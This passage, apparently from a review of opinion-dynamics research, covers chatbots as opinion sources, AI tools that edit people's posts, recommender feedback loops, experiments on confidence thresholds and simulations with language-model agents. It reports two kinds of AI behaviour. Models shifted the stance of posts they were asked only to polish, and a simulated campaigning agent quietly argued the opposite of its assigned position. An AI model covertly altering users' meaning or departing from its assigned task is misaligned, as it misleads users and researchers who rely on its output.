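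The 38.6% is an equally weighted average over all 121 combinations of threshold and model position, so a neutral model counts as much as one at the very end of the scale. Yet Li and colleagues found that, in a mixed population, the standard deviation was smallest when the model sat in the middle and rose towards either extreme. The six people respond in a similar way, as a filtered source at 1 widened their opinions at both thresholds, while one at 0.5 widened them at only one. The average therefore does not describe any particular chatbot, and a different selection of positions and thresholds would give a different percentage.

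The finding that partial reliance protects diversity depends even more on the filter, which assumes that people disregard a chatbot whenever it disagrees with them too much. If everyone were a partial user who always gave the model some weight, the largest distance between any of them and the model would shrink in every round, apart from the random events. They would all end up agreeing with the model, and the 38.6% gain in diversity would become a 100% loss.

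Li and colleagues also report that diversity, measured by the number of opinion clusters, is greatest when non-users, partial users and full users make up about 23%, 71% and 6% of the population (a ratio of about 4:12:1). This maximum occurs at a threshold of zero, where nobody listens to anyone with a different opinion. Non-users and partial users then behave identically, since both keep the opinion they started with, so the split between them cannot affect the number of clusters. The percentages are averages over whichever combinations happened to score highest, and they don't show how many people ought to use chatbots.

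The ratio also depends on how diversity is measured. The standard deviation of opinions is largest with 37% non-users, 31% partial users and 32% full users, at a threshold of 0.13 and a model position of 0.20. Few people would call this population diverse, because a third of it holds exactly the same opinion.

The role of the full users carries over to other models. They all hold the AI model's position and never move, so they affect everyone else as a group of Hegselmann's radicals would. Through them, the AI model influences people who never use it. In the simulations, a larger share of full users led to fewer clusters in the population, including among non-users, but the distances between the remaining non-users tended to grow.

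Li and colleagues propose countering a biased model by adding people with opposite, neutral or random opinions who never change their minds. All three remedies worked about equally well when the model's opinion was −1. The intervention is large, though, because each round has a 0.1 probability of adding two such people, which comes to about 20 over 100 rounds in a population of 100.

### AI that edits messages between people

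The models of Hegselmann, Rodrigo, and Li and colleagues all use a confidence threshold. Two models from 2026 have no threshold and build on the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which people listen to all their contacts, however much they disagree, but stay attached to their first opinion. AI therefore cannot split a group in these models by moving people's opinions so far apart that they stop listening to each other.

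In one of these models, the AI system changes the opinions people appear to express and adds none of its own. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) first tested whether language models do this. They took human-written arguments and posts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and school uniforms, and asked nine models to turn the arguments into posts or improve the posts while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. LinkedIn offered a similar feature for more than two years. A set of five text classifiers scored each original and edited version from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

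The edits shifted opinions in consistent directions. Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic in the post-improvement test except atheism, where it moved them towards "against". Other models followed similar patterns, though on a few topics the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. Tsirtsis and colleagues left out edits that flipped the writer's stance, since few people would publish those, but including them gave similar results.

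The opinion a model expressed when asked did not reliably predict how it edited other people's posts. The correlation between the two was 0.41. On atheism, the models expressed a favourable view but made other people's posts less favourable.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then put the edits into a model of a network. Person j holds the opinion x_j, but the others perceive f(x_j):

$$x_i(t+1) = g_i\, x_i(0) + (1-g_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, f(x_j(t)), \qquad f(x) = rx + (1-r)\nu$$

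The attachment g_i and the weights w_ij are those of the Friedkin-Johnsen model. In this simple form of f, each edit replaces the original opinion with a weighted average of that opinion, with weight r, and ν, with weight 1 − r, where ν is the opinion that the AI system leaves unchanged. The system then acts like an unseen extra neighbour of everyone, whose opinion is always ν.

Small edits add up, because people respond to edited posts and the system edits their responses in turn. If everyone has the same attachment g and influence in the network is balanced, the shift in the average opinion equals the average edit to people's first opinions multiplied by

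$$\frac{1-g}{g + (1-g)(1-r)}$$

Suppose the average first opinion is 0.4, ν is 0.7, r is 0.9 and g is 0.3. A single round of editing moves the average opinion by 0.03. The factor is 1.89, so the population's average ends up 0.057 higher than without AI. Simulations on a Twitter network of about 80,000 users used editing patterns estimated from Gemma, with 60% of users adopting it. The final shift was up to 8.9 times the shift from a single round of editing, and it was largest when people were least attached to their first opinions.

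Tsirtsis and colleagues track the average opinion, not the spread. The choice matters because, in their equation, AI editing can move the average without changing the spread. If everybody listens equally to everybody, they all hear the same average of the edited posts. Each person's final opinion is then g times their first opinion plus a common amount, so the standard deviation is g times its starting value with or without AI editing. In the numerical example, editing shifts the whole distribution up by 0.057 without changing its width. If people mostly hear others who think like them, editing towards ν narrows opinion somewhat, because it makes each group look more moderate to its own members.

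A threshold would change the result. Suppose the six people with a threshold of 0.2 follow the Hegselmann-Krause rule, with their own opinions unedited but everyone else's posts shown to them moved a tenth of the way towards 0.5. B, who is at 0.2, now appears to A to be at 0.23, and C appears to B to be at 0.41, both just beyond the threshold. After two rounds the standard deviation of opinions is 0.339, compared with 0.261 without editing. The edits then slowly draw the outer pairs inwards, and within about 20 rounds everybody is very close to 0.5. A tool that softens what people write could therefore keep their opinions apart at first and bring them together later, so whether a study found that it widened or narrowed the range of views would depend on when the study ended.

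Platforms can adjust such biases. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined the "Explain this post" button on X, which prompts the chatbot Grok to add context to other people's posts. They ran X's published instructions on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion and collected 1,170 contextual claims. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the writer's stance and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the writer's stance and only 4% opposed it. An instruction to provide insights "challenging mainstream narratives" accounted for much of the imbalance, and without it the remaining bias was not statistically significant. A shorter version of the paper, on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, also reports that simple changes to a model's instructions can control the direction of its edits. Because a company can change f quickly, an estimate of f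 needs a date and a version number.

### AI that feeds predictions back

Recommendation systems predict what each person thinks or likes and choose content to match. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops*, ask what happens when those predictions influence the people they describe and the system then learns from the result. Their model also has no confidence threshold. Each stage begins with the platform showing person i a prediction f_i, which shifts the opinion they bring to the conversation:

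$$x_i^{\text{start}} = (1-\beta)\,x_i^* + \beta f_i$$

Here x_i* is the person's innate opinion and β is their susceptibility to the platform. People then talk to their contacts under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, in which each person stays attached to this shifted starting point. The platform observes the opinions they end up expressing and, in the simplest case, uses each person's opinion as its next prediction for them.

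Consensus does not have to be complete for the effect to show, as in an example with two people who hear only each other. Their innate opinions are 0.2 and 0.8, and each gives half their weight to the opinion they start a stage with. Without the platform, they settle at 0.4 and 0.6, because their innate opinions keep them from agreeing fully. Suppose the platform then accurately shows each person their settled opinion, and β, the weight they give it over their innate opinion, is 0.9. They begin the next stage at 0.38 and 0.62, and after talking they are at 0.46 and 0.54. The platform learns these new values and shows them in the following stage. Over repeated stages, the two settle at about 0.486 and 0.514. With β = 0.5, they would settle at 0.44 and 0.56.

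The platform only repeats back to people what they have just said, without arguing for any view. This narrows opinion because people become less attached to their innate views and more attached to their recent ones, which conversation has already moved towards the views of the people they talk to. Wu and colleagues prove that, if everyone has the same susceptibilities and the same number of contacts, the variance of opinion always falls as β rises, while the average doesn't change. The population approaches full agreement as β approaches 1.

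Predictions also link people who have no contact. When the platform cannot observe someone's opinion, it has to guess it from other people's, for instance by using their average. A person who ignores all their acquaintances can still drift towards their opinions through the platform's guesses. *How predictions drive consensus* (Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, ELLIS Institute Tübingen) gives an example: if a shopper looks at five products and buys a laptop, that affects what a stranger sees the next day after looking at the same five.

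Wu and colleagues simulated the loop on two real networks. One consisted of 1,789 Yelp users who had reviewed the same oyster restaurant, with their star ratings as innate opinions. The other consisted of 2,163 members of the social network Pokec, with opinions about smoking taken from their profiles. On the Yelp network, with β set to 1, opinions converged almost completely under all four prediction methods, including ordinary regression and a standard machine-learning model that saw only 80% of users. Although the networks and ratings are real, the simulations assume how strongly people respond to predictions, often with an average β of 0.9, and nobody has shown that a recommender influences people's views on smoking nearly that much. The lock-in study looks for a comparable loop between chatbots and their users in records of real conversations.

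The narrowing caused by accurate predictions depends on the underlying Friedkin-Johnsen model. *Social Learning under Platform Influence* (2022) makes the general point that a platform that matches content to each person differs from a stubborn source, because its position varies between people and changes as their opinions change. If each of the six people from the earlier example has a chatbot that repeats their current opinion, and counts it as one more voice, the chatbot only slows the change in their opinions, because they have no innate opinions for it to displace. After two rounds, the standard deviation of their opinions is 0.284, compared with 0.261 without AI. They eventually split into two camps with a standard deviation of 0.170, compared with 0.166 without AI.

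The same output therefore narrows the range of opinions among people who stay attached to their first views, but delays narrowing among people who do not. If the system is removed, the two people in the prediction example return to opinions of 0.4 and 0.6, while the six people stay in their two camps.

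## Evidence on whether people have confidence thresholds

In bounded-confidence models, a moderate chatbot can unite six people or split them, depending on whether they ignore positions far from their own. The inventors of these models assumed that people do ignore such positions and worked out the consequences. Psychologists had proposed a similar idea forty years earlier. Experimenters have since tested it by showing participants someone else's view and recording how far the participants shift their own.

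### The latitude of acceptance

The psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland set out social judgment theory in 1961. In this theory, people judge a message by how far it is from their current attitude. The positions they find reasonable form their latitude of acceptance, and those they find objectionable form their latitude of rejection.

The edge of the latitude of acceptance is close to what modellers call the confidence threshold. A distant message has no effect in a bounded-confidence model, but in social judgment theory it can move people's views further away from the message's position, which Hovland, Sherif and a colleague called a "boomerang effect" in 1957.

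The influence curve, which gives the average opinion change a message causes at each distance d from the receiver's opinion, can separate these possibilities. Thompson, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention*, write it in a form that covers all of them:

$$\text{shift} = \lambda\,k(d)\,d$$

Here λ is the share of the gap that people close when a message is very near their own view, and k(d) describes how this share changes with distance d, starting from k(0) = 1. If k stays at 1, the curve is a straight line, as in the plain averaging model. With a sharp cut-off, k is 1 up to the threshold ε and 0 beyond it. If k falls smoothly, influence fades gradually with distance, and if k becomes negative, people move away from distant views.

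### Experiments with right answers

In *Social influence and the collective dynamics of opinion formation*, Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013) asked 59 people 15 general-knowledge questions. Participants gave an answer, rated their confidence in it from 1 to 6, saw another participant's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own. In the 885 exchanges, they kept their answer 53% of the time, compromised 43% of the time and adopted the other answer 4% of the time. When they compromised, they moved 40% of the way towards the other answer on average.

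Influence depended on the distance between the two answers, but in a more complicated way than a threshold implies. Moussaïd and colleagues divided the gap between the answers by the participant's own answer, so someone who had said 1,000 and saw 1,500 was at a distance of 0.5. Below 0.3, most people kept their answer and often became more confident in it. Influence was strongest between 0.3 and 1.1, where most people compromised with a partner who was at least as confident as they were. Above 1.1 it weakened, although most people still compromised when the partner was much more confident.

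Only the weakening at long range resembles bounded confidence, and the evidence for it is limited. Few exchanges involved such distances. The distance measure is also lopsided, because an answer below one's own can never be more than 1 away. Someone who said 1,000 and saw 10 therefore counts as at an intermediate distance, and the far zone contains only answers more than twice as high as the participant's. Finally, the boundaries come from a map of what the majority did at each distance. If the share of people keeping their answer rises from 49% to 51%, the map changes from "revise" to "keep" although behaviour has hardly changed.

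A partner's confidence may matter more than how far apart the two opinions are. In a similar experiment in 2015, Andrés Chacoma and Damián Zanette sorted responses into the same three types. *Opinion dynamics in social networks* (2022) reports that the type of response depended on the difference in confidence and did not correlate significantly with the difference in opinion. However, Starnini and colleagues cite an experiment in which people converged more with peers they perceived as close to them, and count it as support for bounded confidence.

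A threshold is hard to test directly because an experimenter cannot set a person's ε. Adams, White and Araujo (2022), in *Person-to-person opinion dynamics*, therefore varied how far people could trust a source. In their online game, players searched for a hidden dot. A blue circle represented the player's own opinion and had an 80% chance of containing the dot. A red circle represented a rumour, which players knew was reliable 20%, 50% or 80% of the time. Players then drew a circle of their own. The 257 participants played 3,760 rounds.

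Adams and colleagues tested a model in which people distrust a rumour that is very far from what they already know, because it is probably wrong. The model predicts that players will ignore a distant red circle. But when the two circles were clearly apart, players moved on average 44% of the way to a source with 80% reliability, 22% at 50% reliability and 13% at 20%. With the least reliable source, the median player hardly moved. People who seem to have a threshold for a source they doubt may therefore have a much wider one, or none, for a source they trust.

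A guess about a dot is very different from a conviction about abortion, and Adams and colleagues concede that players may not have treated the blue circle as their own opinion. People also have a good reason to discount strange answers to factual questions, because those answers are more likely to be mistakes. That reason doesn't apply to questions of values, though people may have other reasons to discount unusual views.

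### Opinions without a right answer

*Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016) reports two experiments on issues that had no correct answer. In the first, 89 sociology students in Groningen gave their opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then saw one other person's opinion, without knowing anything else about that person, and answered again. This produced 617 exchanges.

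The second experiment had 100 participants and 850 exchanges. Before just over half of the exchanges, the experimenters tried to make participants dislike their partner by truthfully revealing that the partner had behaved selfishly in a game, had chosen to send an unfriendly message, or studied a different subject.

The table compares the results with four theoretical curves, which all start from a shift of 0.04 at a distance of 0.2. The measured values come from the regression estimates of Takács and colleagues, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

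| Influence curve | Shift at distance 0.2 | At 0.5 | At 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Sharp cut-off at 0.3 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradual decline | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Repulsion beyond 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Measured, first experiment | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Measured, second experiment, without dislike | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Measured, second experiment, with dislike | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

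All three measured curves are closest to the straight line. The second experiment's curve without dislike has a statistically significant bend where it flattens in the middle, but the curve rises again at larger distances, where a threshold model predicts no shift. Few pairs started as far apart as 0.8, so the last column is the least certain.

An average can hide thresholds that differ from person to person. If some people ignore opinions more than 0.2 away from their own and others ignore only those more than 0.6 away, the average curve bends smoothly and shows no cut-off. But the share of people who ignore a message should then grow with its distance, and the opposite happened. In the exchanges without induced dislike, participants who moved towards their partner had started 0.37 away on average, while those who did not move had started 0.23 away (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2014, *Is there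 negative social influence?*, an earlier version of the paper). Some of those who did not move were probably already so close that they saw nothing to change.

Random variation in people's answers from one time to the next is another explanation for part of the slope. Someone whose first answer was unusually extreme will tend to give a more moderate one the second time. An extreme answer is also likely to be far from a randomly chosen partner's, so this move toward the middle looks like influence that grows with distance. Participants saw a partner's opinion in every condition, so the experiments cannot show how much participants would have moved without seeing one.

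### Do distant views repel?

In the second experiment, 8.7% of participants moved away from a partner's opinion after first seeing it if the experimenters had tried to create dislike, compared with 7.4% if they had not. This difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Participants who moved away had also started closer to their partner than those who moved towards their partner, the opposite of what a boomerang effect requires. Someone who already agrees with a partner can only move away, so small random changes at short distances are counted as repulsion.

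The online game shows the same pattern. Players moved away from the red circle in 23% of rounds, but by more than 50 pixels in only 68 of the 3,760 rounds. The circles overlapped in three quarters of those 68 rounds.

These settings were mild because partners were anonymous, nobody's group identity was at stake, and the attempt to create dislike only lowered the average rating of a partner from 60 to 57 out of 100, still above neutral. Stronger hostility might produce repulsion. Tang, Snijders and Flache (2025), in *An Empirical and Simulation Investigation of Bounded Confidence and Negative Influence*, consider the evidence for both mechanisms debatable, partly because laboratory results may not apply to ordinary life.

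Tang, Snijders and Flache (2023) studied taste in music among adolescents who knew each other. In their preliminary results, a model fitted well if pupils moved towards classmates with fairly similar tastes and away from those with dissimilar ones. When they simulated the estimated model, however, it produced only low levels of polarisation, so repulsion between individuals does not necessarily polarise a whole population.

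Field data can also show apparent repulsion where there is none. Suppose someone at 0.5 has two contacts, at 0.4 and 0.9, and moves to 0.46 after talking to the first. A researcher who knows only the contacts' average, 0.65, will record a move away from it. Thompson and colleagues allowed for this by modelling each person as responding to one contact at a time. They fitted influence curves to 15 datasets, which included data from the experiments of Adams and Takács, Reddit discussions, the Russian social network VKontakte and votes in the US Congress. None of the curves was repulsive at any distance that occurred in the data. Because they fitted a single curve to everyone in a dataset, they could have missed repulsion confined to particular groups or topics.

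### Whom people engage with online

On social media, the evidence for something like a threshold is better, but it concerns a different behaviour. Luan, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, compared users' opinions with those of the people they replied to or followed. (Homophily is the tendency to associate with similar people.) They used three collections of data:

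- replies in Reddit's main US politics forum over 24 months, with more than 100,000 users a month, whom a text classifier placed between anti-Trump (0) and pro-Trump (1);
- replies among 16,791 Italian Twitter users who were discussing COVID-19 vaccination in March 2021;
- Twitter follower networks around six contentious American topics, such as abortion and gun control, with opinions inferred from the news sites that users linked to.

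Luan and colleagues defined the confidence range of each user with at least two contacts as the difference between the highest and lowest opinions among those contacts. The median range was between 0.29 and 0.36 on Reddit, depending on the month, 0.19 in the vaccination debate, and between 0.29 and 0.56 in the follower networks.

These numbers mean little by themselves because the range depends on how many contacts a person has. If opinions were spread evenly from 0 to 1, two randomly chosen people would be 0.33 apart on average, and ten would span 0.82. Luan and colleagues therefore built a null model, an artificial network for comparison, in which each user has the same number of contacts as in the real network but the contacts are chosen at random. The real ranges were narrower than those in the null model by 0.63 standard deviations on Reddit and 0.59 in the vaccination debate, both medium-sized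 effects by statistical convention. The effects were smaller, at 0.34 and 0.27, for the distance to the furthest contact, which is the measure most like a threshold.

A second null model kept the width of each user's range but moved it to a random part of the scale. This tests whether contacts cluster around the user's own opinion and not just around each other. On Reddit, 56% to 60% of users were closer to their furthest contact than in the random version, compared with about 50% expected by chance. In the follower networks, the share was generally above 70%. People apparently choose whom to follow more selectively than whom to answer.

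The confidence range does not estimate ε, despite the similar name. Any set of contacts has a lowest and a highest opinion, so the range exists whether or not people have a cut-off. The range can also be narrow when the contacts' opinions are far from the user's own. For example, a user at 0.2 who argues only with people at 0.6 and 0.7 has a range of 0.1. Like this user, about two in five of the Reddit users replied only to people on one side of their own opinion.

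The study also does not show whose views change anybody's mind, as Luan and colleagues acknowledge. Some replies are attacks, and a platform's recommendations affect whom a user comes across. An earlier analysis of the same Reddit data tracked users over time to test whether their opinions moved as a bounded-confidence model predicts, and found only limited support.

### Selective contact and selective influence

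In the Hegselmann-Krause model, a record of opinions alone cannot show whether people ignore distant views or never encounter them. Suppose people in one town meet everybody but listen only to those whose opinions are within 0.2 of their own, while people in another town listen to everyone they meet but meet only those within 0.2. In both towns, each person averages the opinions within 0.2 of their own, so the same equation describes both. If the towns start from the same opinions, their opinions will match at every step.

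The two towns differ once a chatbot arrives, because people can consult it whatever their views. It is a filtered source in the first town and an unfiltered one in the second. For the six people with a threshold of 0.2, a filtered chatbot at 0.5 left opinions further apart than they would have been without AI, while an unfiltered one brought everyone together. Two populations with the same past could therefore respond to the same chatbot in opposite ways. The findings on Reddit and Twitter fit selective contact at least as well as selective influence. The experiments, in which researchers chose whose opinion people saw, showed little sign of a cut-off.

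Similar people may also change together without influencing each other. Two friends who read the same newspaper may both move from 0.4 to 0.5 after a scandal, one a few weeks after the other, and the second will seem to have followed the first. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect their results for Congress, where influence seemed to weaken with distance, roughly as in a bounded-confidence model, once their model let legislators respond to single colleagues. They also inferred which legislators were connected from the bills they had sponsored together, including bills from later years. An earlier study of the Senate, by Christopher Liu and Sameer Srivastava, used seating plans and committee membership instead and found repulsion.

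### Why a snapshot cannot reveal the threshold

Many modellers have tried to infer the rule that produced a population's opinions from the opinions themselves, but a single survey is not enough to do this. If half a population is at 0.25 and half at 0.75, nobody will move under the Hegselmann-Krause rule at any threshold below 0.5, so the survey is equally compatible with thresholds of 0.05 and 0.45. If everyone agrees, the survey is compatible with every threshold.

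Knowing the starting opinions helps researchers estimate a confidence threshold, but it cannot narrow the estimate to a single value because, as Kurz notes, different thresholds can produce the same sequence of opinions. Any estimate is also specific to the scale on which the researcher measured opinions.

Models with quite different mechanisms can also fit survey data. *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* presents a model in which people exchange arguments for and against a position instead of reacting to the position as a number, and the model closely matches surveyed distributions of opinion. Stefanelli and Seidl (2017) based their simulated people on 841 respondents to a questionnaire about nuclear waste repositories in Switzerland. This makes the first round of the simulation realistic, but the answers cannot show how the respondents would influence each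 other afterwards.

Gestefeld and Lorenz (2023), in *Calibrating an Opinion Dynamics Model to Empirical Opinion Distributions and Transitions*, object that researchers often check only whether a model can produce a general phenomenon such as polarisation. They calibrated their own model both to real opinion distributions and to transitions, the moves that individuals make from one answer to another. The distribution alone doesn't show whether individuals have moved. If two successive surveys find the same two camps of equal size, nobody may have moved, as a standard bounded-confidence model predicts, or a tenth of each camp may have crossed to the other side. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by surveying the same people both times.

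### Estimating influence from individual changes

With records of who saw what and how they responded, a researcher can calculate the likelihood of each candidate rule, which is the probability of the observed responses if that rule were true. Suppose a woman hears three views that differ from her own by 0.1, 0.25 and 0.6. She changes her view after the first two but not the third. Every threshold from 0.25 to just under 0.6 fits these responses equally well.

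A person who keeps her opinion after seeing a message far from it may have no confidence threshold. In the experiments, people left their opinion unchanged more than half the time, often for reasons unrelated to distance. If she ignores half of all messages regardless of their content, an unchanged opinion after a message at a distance of 0.6 is only twice as likely with a threshold below 0.6 as without one. Five such results in a row would be 32 times as likely with the threshold, so establishing one takes repeated observations at long distances. Selective contact makes those observations rare.

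Ignoring non-response can also make a threshold appear where none exists. Suppose that people who respond always move 40% of the way toward the message, and that the share who do not respond rises from 45% for messages close to their own view to 55% for distant ones. The average response falls only slightly, from 22% to 18% of the gap, but the median drops from 40% to zero. A researcher who plots the median will see a sharp cut-off.

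Thompson and colleagues therefore gave their models a fixed probability that a person ignores a message, and tested each model on people whose data they had not used to fit it. Allowing for ignored messages improved the predictions in 13 of the 15 datasets. This change mattered more than the choice of influence curve, and in the online game it removed a bend that had looked like influence fading with distance between opinions. A flexible curve predicted better than a straight line in nine of the 14 datasets where influence was detectable. In the remaining dataset, from VKontakte, friends' opinions were practically useless for predicting changes in a person's opinion.

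A curve can bend without having a threshold, and one step in the analysis makes a threshold harder to find. Following common practice, Thompson and colleagues removed every case in which an opinion stayed exactly the same. These made up 56% to 60% of all cases in the data from Takács and colleagues. They are also the cases that could best confirm or refute a threshold, because a threshold determines when people do not change their opinions.

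A better test would randomly assign people to messages at different distances from their own views, include a group who answer twice without seeing any message, and keep unchanged answers in the analysis. Even then, the result might hold only for one kind of source, because players' trust greatly affected their response to the red circle. Measurements of how people respond to acquaintances are therefore not reliable evidence of whether a chatbot is a filtered source.

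For the no-AI baseline, uncertainty about the curve matters more than uncertainty about the exact value of ε. With a threshold of 0.2, the six people end in two camps. If they instead move towards every view in proportion to its distance, as the Groningen students roughly did, they all end at 0.5 even without AI. A chatbot at 0.5 could then bring them together sooner but could not change where they end up.

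## Simulations that use language models in place of people

Equation-based models need an influence curve, and experiments have not settled what shape it has for people. Some researchers avoid choosing one by having a language model play every member of a population. The simulated people exchange written arguments, and the researchers score the opinions they state after each round. How far each person's opinion shifts depends on the language model's training instead of a formula, which makes the exchanges more lifelike but harder to interpret.

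A simulated person, usually called an agent, begins as a prompt containing a starting opinion and a short description, such as a rural mechanic who doubts that electric cars are practical. Each round, the program adds other agents' messages to the prompt and asks for an updated view. The agent gives a rating or writes text that a second model converts into a number. The program can add an AI assistant's answers to the prompt in the same way.

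### A simulated assistant in simulated groups

Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, used this method to study when an assistant has the most influence. They report 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, such as the claim that parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. They repeated the simulation with Ministral 3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. In each of seven rounds, each agent saw another agent's rating and brief explanation, and in most conditions an assistant's as well. Each agent's prompt included its last four encounters.

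Grisold and Schneider instructed the assistant to agree with the user, disagree or stay neutral. They gave it either the user's last answer, a profile with details such as religion, or no information about the user. Some groups had four similar people, and others had seven people with different backgrounds. They measured influence as the absolute difference between the average final ratings on a five-point scale with and without the assistant.

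In mixed groups, a neutral assistant without the user's profile shifted the average by 0.069 points. An assistant told to disagree shifted it by 0.123 without the profile and by 0.211 with it. Profiles also increased an agreeing assistant's influence, but by less, perhaps because someone who already strongly agrees cannot move any further. They made little difference to a neutral assistant's influence. In like-minded groups, the neutral assistant's influence rose to 0.123, close to that of a disagreeing assistant without a profile (0.128). Grisold and Schneider suggest that similar people push each other towards an extreme and that a neutral assistant interrupts this.

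The largest of these shifts is only about 5% of the scale. The measure also ignores direction, as Grisold and Schneider acknowledge. It does not measure the spread either, so an assistant that moved half the agents up and the other half down by the same amount would score zero. Because an absolute difference is never negative, random variation between runs counts as influence, which may explain part of the higher figure for the smaller, like-minded groups. The three models ranked the instructions similarly (correlations of 0.65 to 0.96), but their results for individual statements were much less similar (0.30 to 0.38).

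### The model's own opinion

Language-model agents tend to drift towards positions they were not assigned. According to *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026), Yun-Shiuan Chuang and colleagues found in 2023 that agents moved towards agreement on accurate information, whatever their personas. Prompting the agents to show confirmation bias could disrupt this convergence.

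Agents' opinions can drift even when the question has no correct answer. In *On the Principles behind Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2024), 18 agents discussed how much funding to give to something called "Thing A". A third started in favour of full funding, a third in favour of partial funding and a third in favour of none. With Llama 3, about 97% ended up supporting partial funding. With Mistral, 91% ended up supporting no funding or declining to name an amount.

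Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, separated this drift from the effect of discussion. They had pairs of agents argue for five rounds about 12 topics, from climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi. The core of their model is

$$\Delta x_i = \alpha\,(x_j-x_i)+\beta\,(b-x_i)$$

Here Δx_i is agent i's change of opinion in one round, and α is the strength of the other agent's influence. The language model leans towards position b on the topic, with strength β. The full version adds a tendency to agree with any statement in the prompt and a pull towards the first speaker's opening view, and makes all the effects fade over time. Brockers and colleagues also asked every question in a negated form to distinguish a tendency to agree from an opinion.

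Suppose two agents start at 0.2 and 0.8. In each round, each agent moves a fraction α = 0.2 of the way toward the other and a fraction β = 0.3 of the way toward a fixed position b = 0.7. After one round they are at 0.47 and 0.65, and the gap between them has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.18. If neither had heard the other, the pull toward b would still have shrunk the gap to 0.42. Convergence in such a simulation is therefore weak evidence that the agents influenced each other.

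For most of the six models, the pull towards b was the strongest effect, ahead of the other agent's influence. Opinions usually settled after a round or two, although with Grok 4.1 Fast the distance between the two agents hardly changed. Further training on Telegram messages with a particular view of climate change moved b towards that view.

*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) found that in larger networks, adding a term for the language model's lean to the classical equations cut the error in predicting the average opinion by up to 88%.

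This lean is mathematically equivalent to an unfiltered AI source at position b, so the simulated people behave as if they were all consulting the same chatbot, even in runs meant to contain no AI.

### Separating discussion from drift

One way to measure the drift is to question the agents repeatedly without letting them talk to each other. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) did this with groups of ten agents, asking about subsidies for electric cars. After each of 20 rounds, the agents answered six survey items. Three were worded in the opposite direction, so an agent that agreed with all six got a neutral score. Opinions ran from −1 to 1, and every group started with a standard deviation of 0.47.

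| Model playing the agents | Final standard deviation with discussion | Without discussion | Best-fitting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 | Pull towards the ends of the scale |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 | Friedkin-Johnsen |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 | Pull towards one fixed point |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | Friedkin-Johnsen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 | Friedkin-Johnsen |
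| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | Undecided |

Compared with runs without discussion, discussion narrowed opinion with four of the six models. A before-and-after comparison alone would suggest that it did so with all six. The Claude Opus 5 agents converged just as much without discussion, and the Claude Sonnet 5 agents ended up further apart with discussion than without it. Each result rests on only a few runs, but the models ranked similarly on a second topic, the four-day working week.

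Stronger personas did not remove the differences between models. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave five of the models firmly committed characters, and every agent stayed on its own side without discussion. After discussion, all the GPT-4.1 agents were still on their original side, but only 60% of the Claude Opus 5 agents were.

Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, tracked 30 agents discussing eight claims. With no outside campaign, the variance of opinions fell by 29% to 45%, so the standard deviation fell by roughly 16% to 26%. The average opinion moved towards rejecting false claims and accepting well-supported ones.

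They then added two campaigning agents, one to argue for each claim and one to argue against it. On the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, the agent assigned to support the claim argued against it in 97% of its messages. The simulated people therefore received almost no misinformation, but anyone who relied on the agents' labels would have concluded that they resisted it.

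### Where bounded-confidence rules fit

There is little evidence for a confidence threshold in these populations. Probine and colleagues found that letting agents give more weight to opinions close to their own added little, though they mention a 2024 study by Ju and colleagues in which the Hegselmann-Krause model described single rounds of discussion well. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues included a bounded-confidence rule among their candidates, and it was not the best fit for any of the six models.

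The Friedkin-Johnsen model does better, and it also fitted most of the language models in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), with Mistral Large the clearest exception. That result is weaker evidence for the model because the test prompt invited agents to take their initial beliefs into account, as the model assumes people do.

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues let agents choose, from the text alone, whose statements to take seriously. GPT-4.1 agents came closer to bounded confidence. They chose peers whose opinions were on average 0.49 closer to their own than those of the peers they dropped, and two separate clusters survived. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 agents showed no such preference and converged. When all agents started neutral, selective attention did not divide them.

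*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) identifies a more basic problem in 73,080 controlled responses from eight small models, most of them responses to a peer's stated confidence in a claim. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of the new opinions lay outside the range between the agent's old opinion and the peer's. No threshold can produce this result, because a threshold only determines which opinions are averaged.

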